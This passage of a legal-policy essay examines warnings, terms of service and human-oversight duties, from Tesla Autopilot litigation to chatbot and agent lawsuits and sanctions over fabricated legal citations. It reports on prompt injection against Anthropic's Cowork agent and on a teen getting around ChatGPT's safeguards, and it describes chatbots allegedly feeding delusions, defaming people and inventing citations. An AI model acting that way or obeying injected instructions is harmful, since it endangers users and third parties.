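The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, challenges the punitive award. It argues that punitive damages are wrong when a company met industry standards, took steps to reduce misuse, or bore less of the blame than someone else, and that Tesla meets all three conditions. It also relies on *Banner*, a state appeals court decision. Federal courts normally follow such decisions on questions of state law, so Bloom needed a reason to reach a different result. Bloom said that *Banner*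 came at an earlier stage, with no apparent evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that rivals had avoided it or that Tesla could have fixed it. That difference is real, but Tesla gave drivers similar warnings in both cases, and the punitive award looks like the part of the verdict most likely to be reduced.

### The case against Tesla

The plaintiffs argued that McGee's carelessness was foreseeable and that Tesla had made it more likely, so they didn't need to show that he was careful. Tesla had identified the hazard and told drivers in writing to use automatic steering only on highways and limited-access roads, but it left them to enforce that limit. The car let McGee use the feature on a road with cross traffic, pedestrians and no center divider.

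The plaintiffs made a similar argument about monitoring. Tesla's records showed that McGee kept failing to pay attention and that the system kept letting him turn it back on. When a driver has ignored a warning 23 times, the seller has good evidence that he will ignore the next one. NHTSA later reviewed hundreds of crashes and similarly concluded that Autopilot's controls were weak.

The plaintiffs also said Tesla's marketing had undercut its warnings. In a 2016 video, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of the video, and one of its cars crashed during filming. Two days before McGee's crash, Musk said Autopilot would need to detect hands on the wheel for perhaps six more months. He predicted that by the following year at the latest, human intervention would make driving less safe.

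A driver who believed this would have had reason to see the instruction to stay attentive as a legal formality. But the evidence that the video or Musk's remarks influenced McGee is weak. Nobody showed that he had seen or heard them, and he said Musk had not affected his decision to buy the car. He did say he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving without their hands on the wheel.

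The marketing still mattered legally, because Florida's test depends on what an ordinary consumer would expect, and Bloom allowed it as evidence on whether the danger was obvious. But it couldn't support a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation, which she dismissed because Benavides Leon and Angulo had never relied on anything Tesla said. Bystanders rarely rely on a carmaker's advertising, even when it affects the driver who hits them.

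The Chamber may have weakened its own defense of Tesla's warnings. It says that they were sufficient, but also that adding warnings about commonsense risks would lead people to ignore warnings altogether, and it cites a news article on why most consumers ignore labels. The Third Restatement gives a similar reason for not letting a warning replace a safer design.

### The name "Autopilot" and the settlements

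California's Department of Motor Vehicles separately challenged the name "Autopilot", and in December 2025 it adopted an administrative judge's decision that Tesla's use of the name was misleading. NHTSA had already concluded that the name could lead drivers to trust the system too much. These findings make it harder for Tesla to argue that its warnings were the only message drivers received, but they don't show that the name caused any particular crash.

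Tesla settled further cases in June and September 2026. When a case settles, no court decides who was right. Suppose a company thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning but would owe $100 million if it lost. Going to trial would lose it an average of $20 million plus legal fees, so settling for $15 million saves money even though it expects to win. After the Miami verdict, Tesla had more reason to worry about the size of a loss, whatever it thought of its chances.

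### Why McGee is a poor test of impossible vigilance

McGee was looking for his phone, not trying and failing to watch the road. Any driver can leave a phone on the floor, and the duty to do so doesn't depend on how long people can sustain attention. So the jury didn't have to decide whether Tesla had asked for something humanly impossible. We also can't tell which of the alleged defects persuaded the jury, or how much the warning claim mattered.

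The verdict shows that a jury can hold a carmaker partly responsible even when the driver knew his duty, broke it and admitted it. But it doesn't bind other courts. A ruling from the Eleventh Circuit would carry more weight, although Florida's courts would still have the last word on Florida law.

A driver who keeps their hands on the wheel and eyes on the road may still find their mind wandering after an uneventful hour. A jury would probably blame this driver less than McGee. If it assigned the driver 20 percent of the fault for the same $129 million in losses, Tesla's share would rise from $42.6 million to $103.2 million.

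The plaintiff might have more trouble proving that a better design would have helped. A camera could have caught McGee reaching for the floor, and a long suspension might have kept Autopilot off that day. Neither would reliably work against a driver who is facing the road but thinking about something else. A person hurt by that driver would have a stronger claim if Tesla could have blocked Autopilot on that road or made the car brake on its own.

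## What disclaimers for chatbots and agents say and how courts treat them

Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive for the whole trip. Chatbot companies ask for less, at least in the line under the text box. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to check important information. A screenshot in Simon Willison's *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent* (2026) shows that Anthropic's line for Claude in January 2026 was "Please double-check responses".

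Both lines give the user a duty to check, but OpenAI lets the user decide which answers matter. Read literally, Anthropic's line covers every response, including low-stakes ones. Checking those usually takes more effort than it is worth, so a sensible user will often ignore that instruction.

The companies ask for more in their terms of service. In its 2025 consumer terms, OpenAI required users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Anthropic told users to confirm accuracy independently before relying on an answer. Google told them not to rely on its AI services for medical, legal or financial advice. Microsoft said in its October 2025 terms for consumer Copilot that the assistant was for entertainment only, which is hard to reconcile with advertising it as a companion for everyday tasks.

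Companies also ask users to monitor agents. In 2025 Google advised developers to closely supervise important tasks when using its Gemini model for operating a computer. Microsoft told Windows users to turn on experimental agent features only if they understood the security implications. OpenAI built some supervision into its Atlas browser, where the agent pauses on sensitive sites, such as bank sites, to make sure the user is watching. This pause is more like a car's driver monitoring than a warning, though it can't show whether the user understands what the agent is doing.

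### Anthropic's advice to Cowork users

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for people who don't program, on January 12, 2026. It can read and change files, browse the web and run commands. Anthropic's help page *Using Cowork safely*, captured that February, told users to "Monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection." Prompt injection means hidden instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.

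Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, replied that he does "not think it is fair" to ask this of ordinary users. His own test of Cowork helps explain why. He asked it to find unpublished drafts among his files, and it ran a command on a folder with a long, strange name and then made 44 web searches. He inferred from the name that Anthropic had put his files in a sealed environment, which was reassuring. Someone without his training could easily have found the name alarming or not noticed it.

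In signal detection terms, such a user has a low d′, meaning they have trouble telling errors from normal operation, because normal operation already looks strange. Telling the user to watch harder doesn't raise d′.

Willison also called the warning honest, because Anthropic can filter out many attacks but can't guarantee that none will get through. Anthropic gave a similar reason at the launch, describing agent safety as "still an active area of development in the industry". It added that Cowork might be some people's first tool that went beyond simple conversation, so they should take precautions while learning how it worked. The company had trained Claude to refuse malicious instructions and used automated classifiers to scan untrusted content, but wrote that the chance of an attack was "still non-zero".

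Anthropic also gave more practical advice on the help page. It told users not to expect to validate every command, but to watch for files or websites they hadn't mentioned, or for a task growing beyond what they had asked. This partly answers Willison's objection, because a person who asked Claude to sort receipts doesn't need to know how to program to find it odd that Claude is reading their email. But they have to be watching when it happens and act before the agent finishes.

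Other advice required no vigilance. Users could deny Claude access to financial documents, give it a dedicated folder and keep backups. They can decide on each of these once, without hurry, before the task starts.

Anthropic later changed the product more than the warning. *Use Claude Cowork safely*, in a version from after October 6, 2026, still includes the instruction to monitor for suspicious actions. But Claude now runs its code in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers, and it must get permission before it permanently deletes files or opens a new application on the user's computer. In the mode that approves actions automatically, Claude reviews each action and blocks any it judges unsafe. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts, unfamiliar tools and actions that would be hard to undo. Most of these changes are guards, which safety engineers rank above warnings.

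Scheduled tasks run while the user is away, and Anthropic acknowledges that people "can't monitor these tasks in real time". It advises them to start with low-risk tasks, leave out sensitive data and review the results after each run. People are better able to check results afterwards than to monitor a task as it runs.

In a section of the same page called "Your responsibility", Anthropic tells users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. The February version had a similar section that covered published content, purchases and changes to data. The later version adds scheduled tasks and actions Claude takes by operating the user's computer, so users are responsible for work that Anthropic says they can't watch.

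It is partly fair to hold the user responsible, because the user decides what to schedule and what Claude can access, and someone who selects "Skip all approvals" has chosen to go without a safeguard. Blaming the user is much harder to justify if hidden instructions mislead Claude and Anthropic's screening misses them. Anthropic concedes that Claude could act on such instructions "before you notice".

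Anthropic also suggests starting with lower-stakes tasks on the computer and building trust gradually, as with a new colleague. The experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that this works only if users find out when Claude has made a mistake.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

A disclaimer can also appear inside an answer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted how often AI models included one when responding to medical questions. They collected 500 questions based on common health searches and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin conditions. In early 2025 they submitted each one three times to models released since 2022. They counted a response as having a disclaimer if the model explicitly stated that it wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

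The 2022 model included disclaimers in 26.3 percent of its answers to the written questions. The rate fell to 12.4 percent for the 2023 models, 7.5 percent for the 2024 models and 0.97 percent for the 2025 models. For images, it fell from 19.6 percent for the 2023 models to 1.05 percent for the 2025 models.

The starting figure of 26.3 percent comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the yearly averages partly reflect which models the researchers included. But the disclaimer rate also fell among OpenAI's models, to 16.5 percent for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception for images and included disclaimers in 68.8 percent of its answers about chest X-rays.

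Sharma and colleagues tested the models through programming interfaces, so people using the companies' apps might have seen more disclaimers. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and later models could behave differently.

The researchers also left out sentences advising people to consult a doctor, because these don't describe the model's limits. That makes the decline harder to interpret as a loss of safety, since a model could have dropped all of its disclaimers and still told people to see a doctor every time. "See a doctor today" is the kind of explicit direction that Wogalter and colleagues recommend, while a worried person learns almost nothing about what to do next from "I am an AI."

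Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the situation is, which is a good idea because it could limit habituation. The models they tested did this to some extent with images, adding disclaimers more often when the image showed a likely cancer or pneumonia. The pattern was less sensible for written questions, where disclaimers appeared, across all the models, in 14.1 percent of answers about managing symptoms but only 2.5 percent of those about medication safety and drug interactions.

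Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a pastor sued in July over medical advice that he says led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Neither report describes a ruling on these allegations.

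A company sued over a chatbot's answer could use a disclaimer to argue that no reasonable reader would have believed the answer, that the user had agreed by contract to limit the company's liability, or that the warning made the design reasonably safe. These arguments depend on different facts and don't work against the same people.

### What a reasonable reader would believe

The argument about belief matters most in defamation cases, and it helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist named Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation. ChatGPT falsely told him that someone had accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the foundation.

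Riehl was unusually hard to mislead. He sat on the foundation's board, knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. The lawsuit was also more recent than the information in his version of ChatGPT. Within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it (Goldman, 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

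The disclaimers also helped OpenAI on the question of fault. Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The court treated OpenAI's warnings to users and its work to reduce errors as evidence against actual malice. It also rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters also admitted he had suffered no actual damages, so he would have had trouble winning regardless of the disclaimers.

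Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was too weak to reveal much about other claims, but points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation liability, suits of this kind are pointless. Walters had objected to letting disclaimers defeat liability. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), his lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who passes on a rumor after admitting that it may be untrue. The comparison is a good one, because a listener who knows the gossip well may discount the story, but someone else may believe it. A disclaimer under the text box also isn't included when a user copies the answer into an email.

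Google tried to use the Georgia ruling in Delaware, where the activist Robby Starbuck is suing it over 22 statements that he says its AI made about him between August and October 2025, including false accusations of sexual assault. Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the output. In July, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Nothing before her showed what the disclaimers said, how prominent they were or who had seen them, so she did not yet decide what effect they had.

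Adams also explained why *Walters* didn't settle the matter. The Georgia court ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, while she had to assume Starbuck's allegations were true. Delaware law doesn't require proof that the person who received a statement believed it. And Starbuck says he complained to Google's legal department before the 22 statements appeared. If he proves this, a general warning that AI makes mistakes will be a weak defense, because he will have told Google about a particular mistake it could have tried to fix.

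Courts have also considered the argument that users could have checked what a chatbot told them. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after his trip, but linked to a page on Air Canada's site with the correct rule, which didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that he could have found the rule there. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided that he had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another, and no duty to check one against the other. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

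The Air Canada ruling came from a tribunal that handles small disputes and whose decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also hadn't shown that it warned customers about the chatbot, so the ruling doesn't settle what effect a clear disclaimer would have had. But it does show the problem with expecting customers to check a chatbot's answer when the company also supplies the source they would check it against. Professionals may have a greater duty to check, and judges have sanctioned lawyers who filed invented citations without verifying them.

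A Munich court went further in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely connected two publishers with scams. Google argued that informed users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could have disproved it, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The court added that requiring users to verify every link "would significantly diminish the very utility of the feature".

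That remark applies to chatbots too. A company sells an assistant because it saves people the work of finding and reading sources, then tells them to do that work anyway. The company can reasonably reply that users who check a few important answers still save most of the time. In the Munich case, though, a user who checked would have had to notice that none of the linked sources connected the publishers to the scams. The court also thought Google could have compared the summary with its sources itself.

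Nothing in the Munich summaries indicated that they might be unreliable, so the court didn't have to decide whether a visible disclaimer would have protected Google. The ruling is a preliminary injunction, and Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google plans to appeal. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) notes that Google continues to argue that "people can dig deeper and verify", an argument the court rejected.

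*Walters* and *Moffatt* reached different results largely because Riehl had good reasons to doubt the chatbot's answer and the airline's customer had none. A disclaimer may therefore help a company most in court when the reader was already suspicious, which is also when it does the least to prevent harm.

### What a contract can limit, and for whom

A company can also use its terms to limit what a user may recover. OpenAI's 2025 consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. If a user lost $5,000 by relying on ChatGPT for a tax calculation, a court that enforced the cap could limit the user's recovery to that amount, even if OpenAI was at fault.

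Such terms protect a company much less when a product injures someone. Under the Third Restatement, a seller's disclaimers and a buyer's waivers don't bar an otherwise valid product liability claim when a new product harms a person. The EU's new directive has a similar rule. A company therefore has reason to argue that its chatbot is a service or a form of speech, not a product.

The cap also can't bind people who never accepted it, because a contract depends on agreement. If it did, a company and its customer could agree to leave a stranger with the cost of an injury.

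Lawsuits over one murder-suicide fall on both sides of this distinction. A former tech worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, both estates are involved in suits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions. OpenAI can at least argue that Soelberg's estate is bound by the terms he accepted. It can't plausibly argue that his mother's estate is bound by them too, because she wasn't part of his conversations with ChatGPT. Even if she had an account, her agreement would have covered her own use of it, not her son's.

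A woman suing as Doe is in a similar position. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says ChatGPT fed the delusions of a man who was stalking her, and that OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict his account. Telling the man to double-check ChatGPT's answers didn't protect her, and she couldn't check them herself.

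Third parties still have to prove their case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI is asking a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. That defense doesn't depend on anyone accepting terms. Walters was also a third party who had never agreed to any terms, but his claim still failed, partly because of what Riehl believed.

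A company could write terms that require users to reimburse it for claims by other people. If a victim won, the loss would then move from the company to the user, but few individual users could pay the damages for a death. State governments aren't parties to the terms either. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026.

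### When the claim is about design

A disclaimer about accuracy is a weak answer to a claim that a product was dangerous for other reasons. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged, among other things, that the app didn't confirm users' ages and drew her son into an intense attachment. The app reminded users that everything the characters said was made up. That might persuade users not to believe a character's claims, but they can still become attached to a character they know is fictional.

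In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the design and warning claims go ahead. Lawyers disagree about whether she decided that the chatbot was a "product". Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes that question as still open. Other accounts say she treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because she was deciding only whether the case could continue. The parties later settled, so no court ruled on whether the design was defective or how much the reminder counted.

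The question is also unsettled in California, where many of the cases against OpenAI are pending. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes a social media case there in which the court held that the platforms weren't products, and the plaintiffs then won on negligence. Other California courts have decided differently. A plaintiff who loses on this point can still argue that the company was careless, but the Third Restatement's rule that a waiver doesn't bar a product liability claim may no longer help.

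*Raine v. OpenAI* will test whether a company can defend itself by arguing that the user broke its terms. Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. In its reply that November, OpenAI argued that he had misused ChatGPT. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company cited its usage policies, which "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm". According to Dataconomy, OpenAI also cited an FAQ that tells users to verify information before acting on it.

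The FAQ has little to do with the family's claim, because verifying ChatGPT's statements wouldn't have protected a teenager whose danger came from his state of mind and how the conversation developed. The prohibition on self-harm is more relevant, but it requires people to stop using the product when they may be least able to control what they do. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

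OpenAI has a stronger defense than its terms of use. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. A referral during a dangerous conversation is far more specific than the disclaimer under the text box. OpenAI could also compare getting around the safeguards to Hood's removal of the guards from his saw, which defeated his claim against Ryobi.

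But the 100 referrals could also hurt OpenAI, because they suggest that the system repeatedly detected signs of danger and continued the conversation, much as Tesla's software kept letting McGee turn Autopilot back on. The family alleges that ChatGPT failed to disengage. A jury could ask whether ending such conversations or alerting a parent would have been a reasonable alternative design, and whether it would have prevented this death.

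The case is moving slowly, and no court appears to have ruled on the breach-of-terms defense by early December 2026. In February a San Francisco judge approved the coordination of 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), covers suits from Los Angeles and San Francisco. By August Judge Ethan Schulman had the cases and had approved a team of lawyers to lead them for the plaintiffs, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports. In November the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

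If a user's breach of the terms were a complete defense, a company could prohibit every dangerous use it foresaw and leave the design unchanged. That would undo the rule that designers must allow for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI's prohibition may count as evidence that Adam was partly at fault, but it is also evidence that the company knew people might use ChatGPT this way.

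## Which oversight duties users can realistically carry

A company can write duties into its terms that hardly anyone could perform. To judge whether a duty is fair, a court or designer has to look at both the task and the person doing it. Several researchers have described the conditions human oversight needs to work. They mostly had hospitals, employers and government agencies in mind, but these conditions matter at least as much for a customer at home, who has no training and no colleagues.

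Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions:

- Causal power means that the person can do something that makes a relevant difference. Someone with a broken stop button doesn't have it.
- Epistemic access means that they know enough to recognize the risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
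- Self-control means that they can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their mind on the task.
- Fitting intentions means that they want to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. In one of their examples, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that "a normal person cannot help but let their mind wander". By their definition, that person is neither an effective safeguard nor morally responsible for the lapse, but a seller's warning might still shift the legal blame to that person.

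The definition needs one qualification, because people can be responsible for getting into a situation they can't handle, as when a driver sets out on a long trip after a night without sleep. The conditions also come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much of each is enough.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits the knowledge condition into three parts. Evidence of a problem has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Users of AI products fail at each point. They may have no evidence of a silent error, overlook the one dangerous command among many prompts, or read a command without understanding what it will do.

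Under this definition, oversight is also deliberate, meaning an organization chooses and trains particular people for the role. Tapping "I agree" on the day a new car arrives involves no such selection or training.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies from around the world and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms, although most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. Green proposes to presume that oversight is ineffective until an agency shows otherwise. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would test human oversight of it in a lab, first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The same presumption is at least as reasonable for a company that sells a product to millions of people and can afford the tests.

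### Six questions to ask about a duty

These accounts reduce to six questions that a court or a designer could ask about any instruction to supervise:

1. Can the user see the error, or find it with a check they know how to do?
2. Is there enough time between the first sign of trouble and the harm?
3. Does the task fit human attention, or does it depend on watching for rare events for a long time?
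4. Can the user do something that would prevent the harm?
5. Is the effort proportionate to what is at stake?
6. Has the seller tested whether ordinary users can do it?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the duty can't prevent the harm, however willing the user is. The fifth question applies the rule that a check should be less of a burden than the loss it can be expected to prevent. Users can perform a duty that fails only this test, but sensible people will skip it.

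The sixth is about whether anyone has tested the duty. An untested duty might still be fair, but the seller should bear the uncertainty because the seller could have removed it by testing.

The list deliberately omits fitting intentions because the six questions are about whether a user could have done the job. It makes sense to ask whether the user tried only if they could have succeeded. It was fair to ask this of McGee, the driver in the Miami case who reached for his phone.

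The kind of test the sixth question calls for can be small. Suppose a seller has each tester use a driving system for two hours and plants one failure at an unpredictable moment. If 119 testers in a row catch it, the seller can be about 95 percent confident that such users miss fewer than 2.5 percent of such failures, because a miss rate of 2.5 percent would produce a run like that only about one time in 20 (0.975^119 ≈ 0.049). That takes 238 hours of testing, which a carmaker can easily afford. The result would still somewhat overstate how reliably users catch failures, since testers know they are in a study and haven't had months to grow complacent.

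The table applies the questions to six duties. The answers are judgments based on the evidence about drivers, doctors and developers, and a particular product could do better or worse.

| Duty | Can the user see the error? | Is there time? | Does it fit attention? | Can the user prevent the harm? | Is it worth the effort? | Results of tests with people | Fair to assign? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
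| Watching the road for hours | Often | Sometimes | No | Usually | Doubtful | Poor | Not as the main safeguard |
| Taking over after a ten-second alert | Yes, if the car detects the problem | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes | Needed for each system | Yes, with a fallback |
| Confirming a legal citation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Little doubt that lawyers can | Yes |
| Reviewing a drafted medical message | Sometimes | If the employer allows it | Partly | Yes | Depends on the message | Poor | In part |
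| Approving an agent's hundredth prompt | Often not | Yes | No | Yes | Rarely | Poor | No |
| Spotting manipulation of an agent | Rarely | Often not | No | Only before the agent acts | No | Few | No |

Watching the road combines several duties. Not texting and not driving drunk pass easily, and every driver has those duties with or without the software. Staying alert for hours in case the software fails does not pass the third question. It may not pass the first two either for some of the failures NHTSA is investigating, such as a car that stops at a red light and then drives through it.

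If a car gives a ten-second alert before the person must take over, the person no longer has to watch for a rare event. Ten seconds is enough to look up and take the wheel, though perhaps not to understand a complicated situation. The duty is therefore fair only if the car can stop safely on its own when nobody responds. The alert also doesn't help with failures that the car doesn't detect.

The medical message is the hardest case. A doctor is trained to recognize a possible blood clot, can take time over the draft and can rewrite it, yet doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. It seems fair to hold doctors responsible for an obvious error in a message they signed, such as advice to take ten times the normal dose. It is less fair when the draft leaves out a warning sign and the clinic has allowed thirty seconds per message, because whoever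 set that pace shares the responsibility.

Users are in a much weaker position in the last two rows. After 50 or more prompts, only about 5 percent of the testers in Anthropic's study rejected a dangerous command. Someone who hides instructions in a web page doesn't want the user to notice them. It is fair to ask users to decide beforehand which folders and accounts the agent may reach.

### Lawyers who cite cases that don't exist

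A lawyer's duty to confirm citations passes the test more clearly than any other duty in the table. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief she had written largely or entirely with AI. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. The brief described one earlier decision as reversing a sanctions award, but that decision had affirmed the award.

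Fifteen of the fabricated quotations were attributed to real court decisions, so the lawyer could have caught them by searching each decision for the quoted words, which is free on sites such as Google Scholar and CourtListener. The sixteenth was attributed to the other side's brief, which she could have searched in the same way. To catch the other misstatements, she would have had to read the decisions or check the record of her own case. She could have worked through a finite list at her own pace, and deleting a bad quotation would have removed the harm.

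A lookup also finds nearly every invented quotation, whereas the programmers who checked an AI's code caught only 39 percent of silent errors. Suppose 5 percent of an AI's citations are false and a lookup catches 95 percent of those. If a lookup takes five minutes and the lawyer doing it charges $300 an hour, it costs $25. It is therefore worth doing whenever a false citation would cost more than about $530, and the fine alone was almost five times that.

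Confirming that a decision supports the lawyer's argument takes longer than confirming that it exists, because the lawyer has to read the decision. Elrod notes that fabrications are now often false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognize than invented cases. The duty has become more work as the models have improved, but lawyers are trained to read decisions.

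Lawyers had a duty to check their citations before chatbots existed, and they owe it to the court and their clients whatever an AI company's terms say. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit considered requiring lawyers to certify that they had used no AI or that a human had checked its text. It decided that existing duties were enough. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that another federal appeals court, in *United States v. Farris*, held that the duty to verify citations applies "no matter the tools attorneys use". That court removed the defendant's appointed lawyer and refused to pay him for the appeal, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

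A third appeals court said attorneys have a "fundamental duty" to confirm that the cases they cite exist, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*.

Courts don't apply the duty equally to everyone. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions about AI-invented material. Of the 50 decisions in it dated between April 22 and May 6, 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. It lists a monetary penalty in nine of the lawyers' cases and in none of the others' cases. Most of the people without lawyers received a warning or lost the argument that relied on the false citation. They can be fined, and some have been ordered to pay costs, but judges seem to expect less of people who may not know how to look up a case.

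Time seems to matter too. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but sanctioned only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third took responsibility for the errors but said he had received the filing at the last minute.

### Why lawyers keep breaking a duty they can perform

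The sanctions haven't ended the problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in Charlotin's database in late December 2025, about 90 percent of them from that year. By early May 2026 there were 1,398. The AI vendor Vaquill reports 2,184 by October 10, including 1,492 from the United States.

The database grew by fewer than two decisions a day on average in 2025 and by about five a day in 2026. Elrod wrote in February that the problem was "getting worse—not better". But the pace was slightly lower between May and October than between late December and early May, so it may have leveled off. Late additions to the database could change that.

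These figures can't show whether sanctions deter lawyers, because nobody knows how many briefs lawyers draft with AI. If lawyers used AI three times as often and made half as many mistakes per brief, the number of decisions would still rise by half.

They do show that even trained professionals who face a real threat of punishment don't always carry out a feasible duty. Pfefferkorn, who writes for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses. Large firms have the same trouble. Sullivan & Cromwell apologized to a bankruptcy judge in April for a filing with invented citations, according to Calvert. Prosecutors and judges appear in the database too. The Supreme Court of Georgia barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and threw out a trial court's order in the same case.

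Some of these lawyers may have trusted the wrong tool. Legal research products that draw on real case databases still invented material at rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer who thinks a product has already checked the citations has less reason to check them again, a problem known as automation complacency.

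The duty is still fair. When the Fifth Circuit asked the lawyer how she had verified her brief, she didn't describe any steps, and the court concluded that she had taken none. A check would have worked, but she never started one, whereas a driver may try to pay attention and still find their mind wandering.

The breaches are still a reason to automate the check. When a lawyer skips it, the client can lose the lawyer or an argument. Software can confirm that a case exists and contains a quoted sentence, and Charlotin has built a tool that checks references for invented material. A court could run such a tool on every filing, though the lawyer would still have to judge whether the case supports the argument.

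### How the UK, the UN and the EU divide the work

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to meeting the test, because it makes a person's duties depend on whether the car needs watching. The government can authorize a self-driving feature only if the car can drive safely and legally without someone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. While such a feature is on, the person in the driver's seat may be a "user-in-charge", who can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the company behind the feature answers to the regulator.

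The user-in-charge must still meet duties such as insuring the car, and must take over when the car issues a transition demand, an alert that gives them a set period to respond. The immunity ends when that period ends. The Act therefore assigns them the second duty in the table but not the first. The immunity covers criminal offences, and people injured by a self-driving car can claim from its insurer under an earlier law.

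The Act does little for someone supervising a Level 2 car, who legally has all of a driver's duties even if supervising is harder than driving. The Act does make it an offence to market a car in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself. That should make it riskier for a company to tell customers in the manual to watch the road while suggesting in a video that they don't need to.

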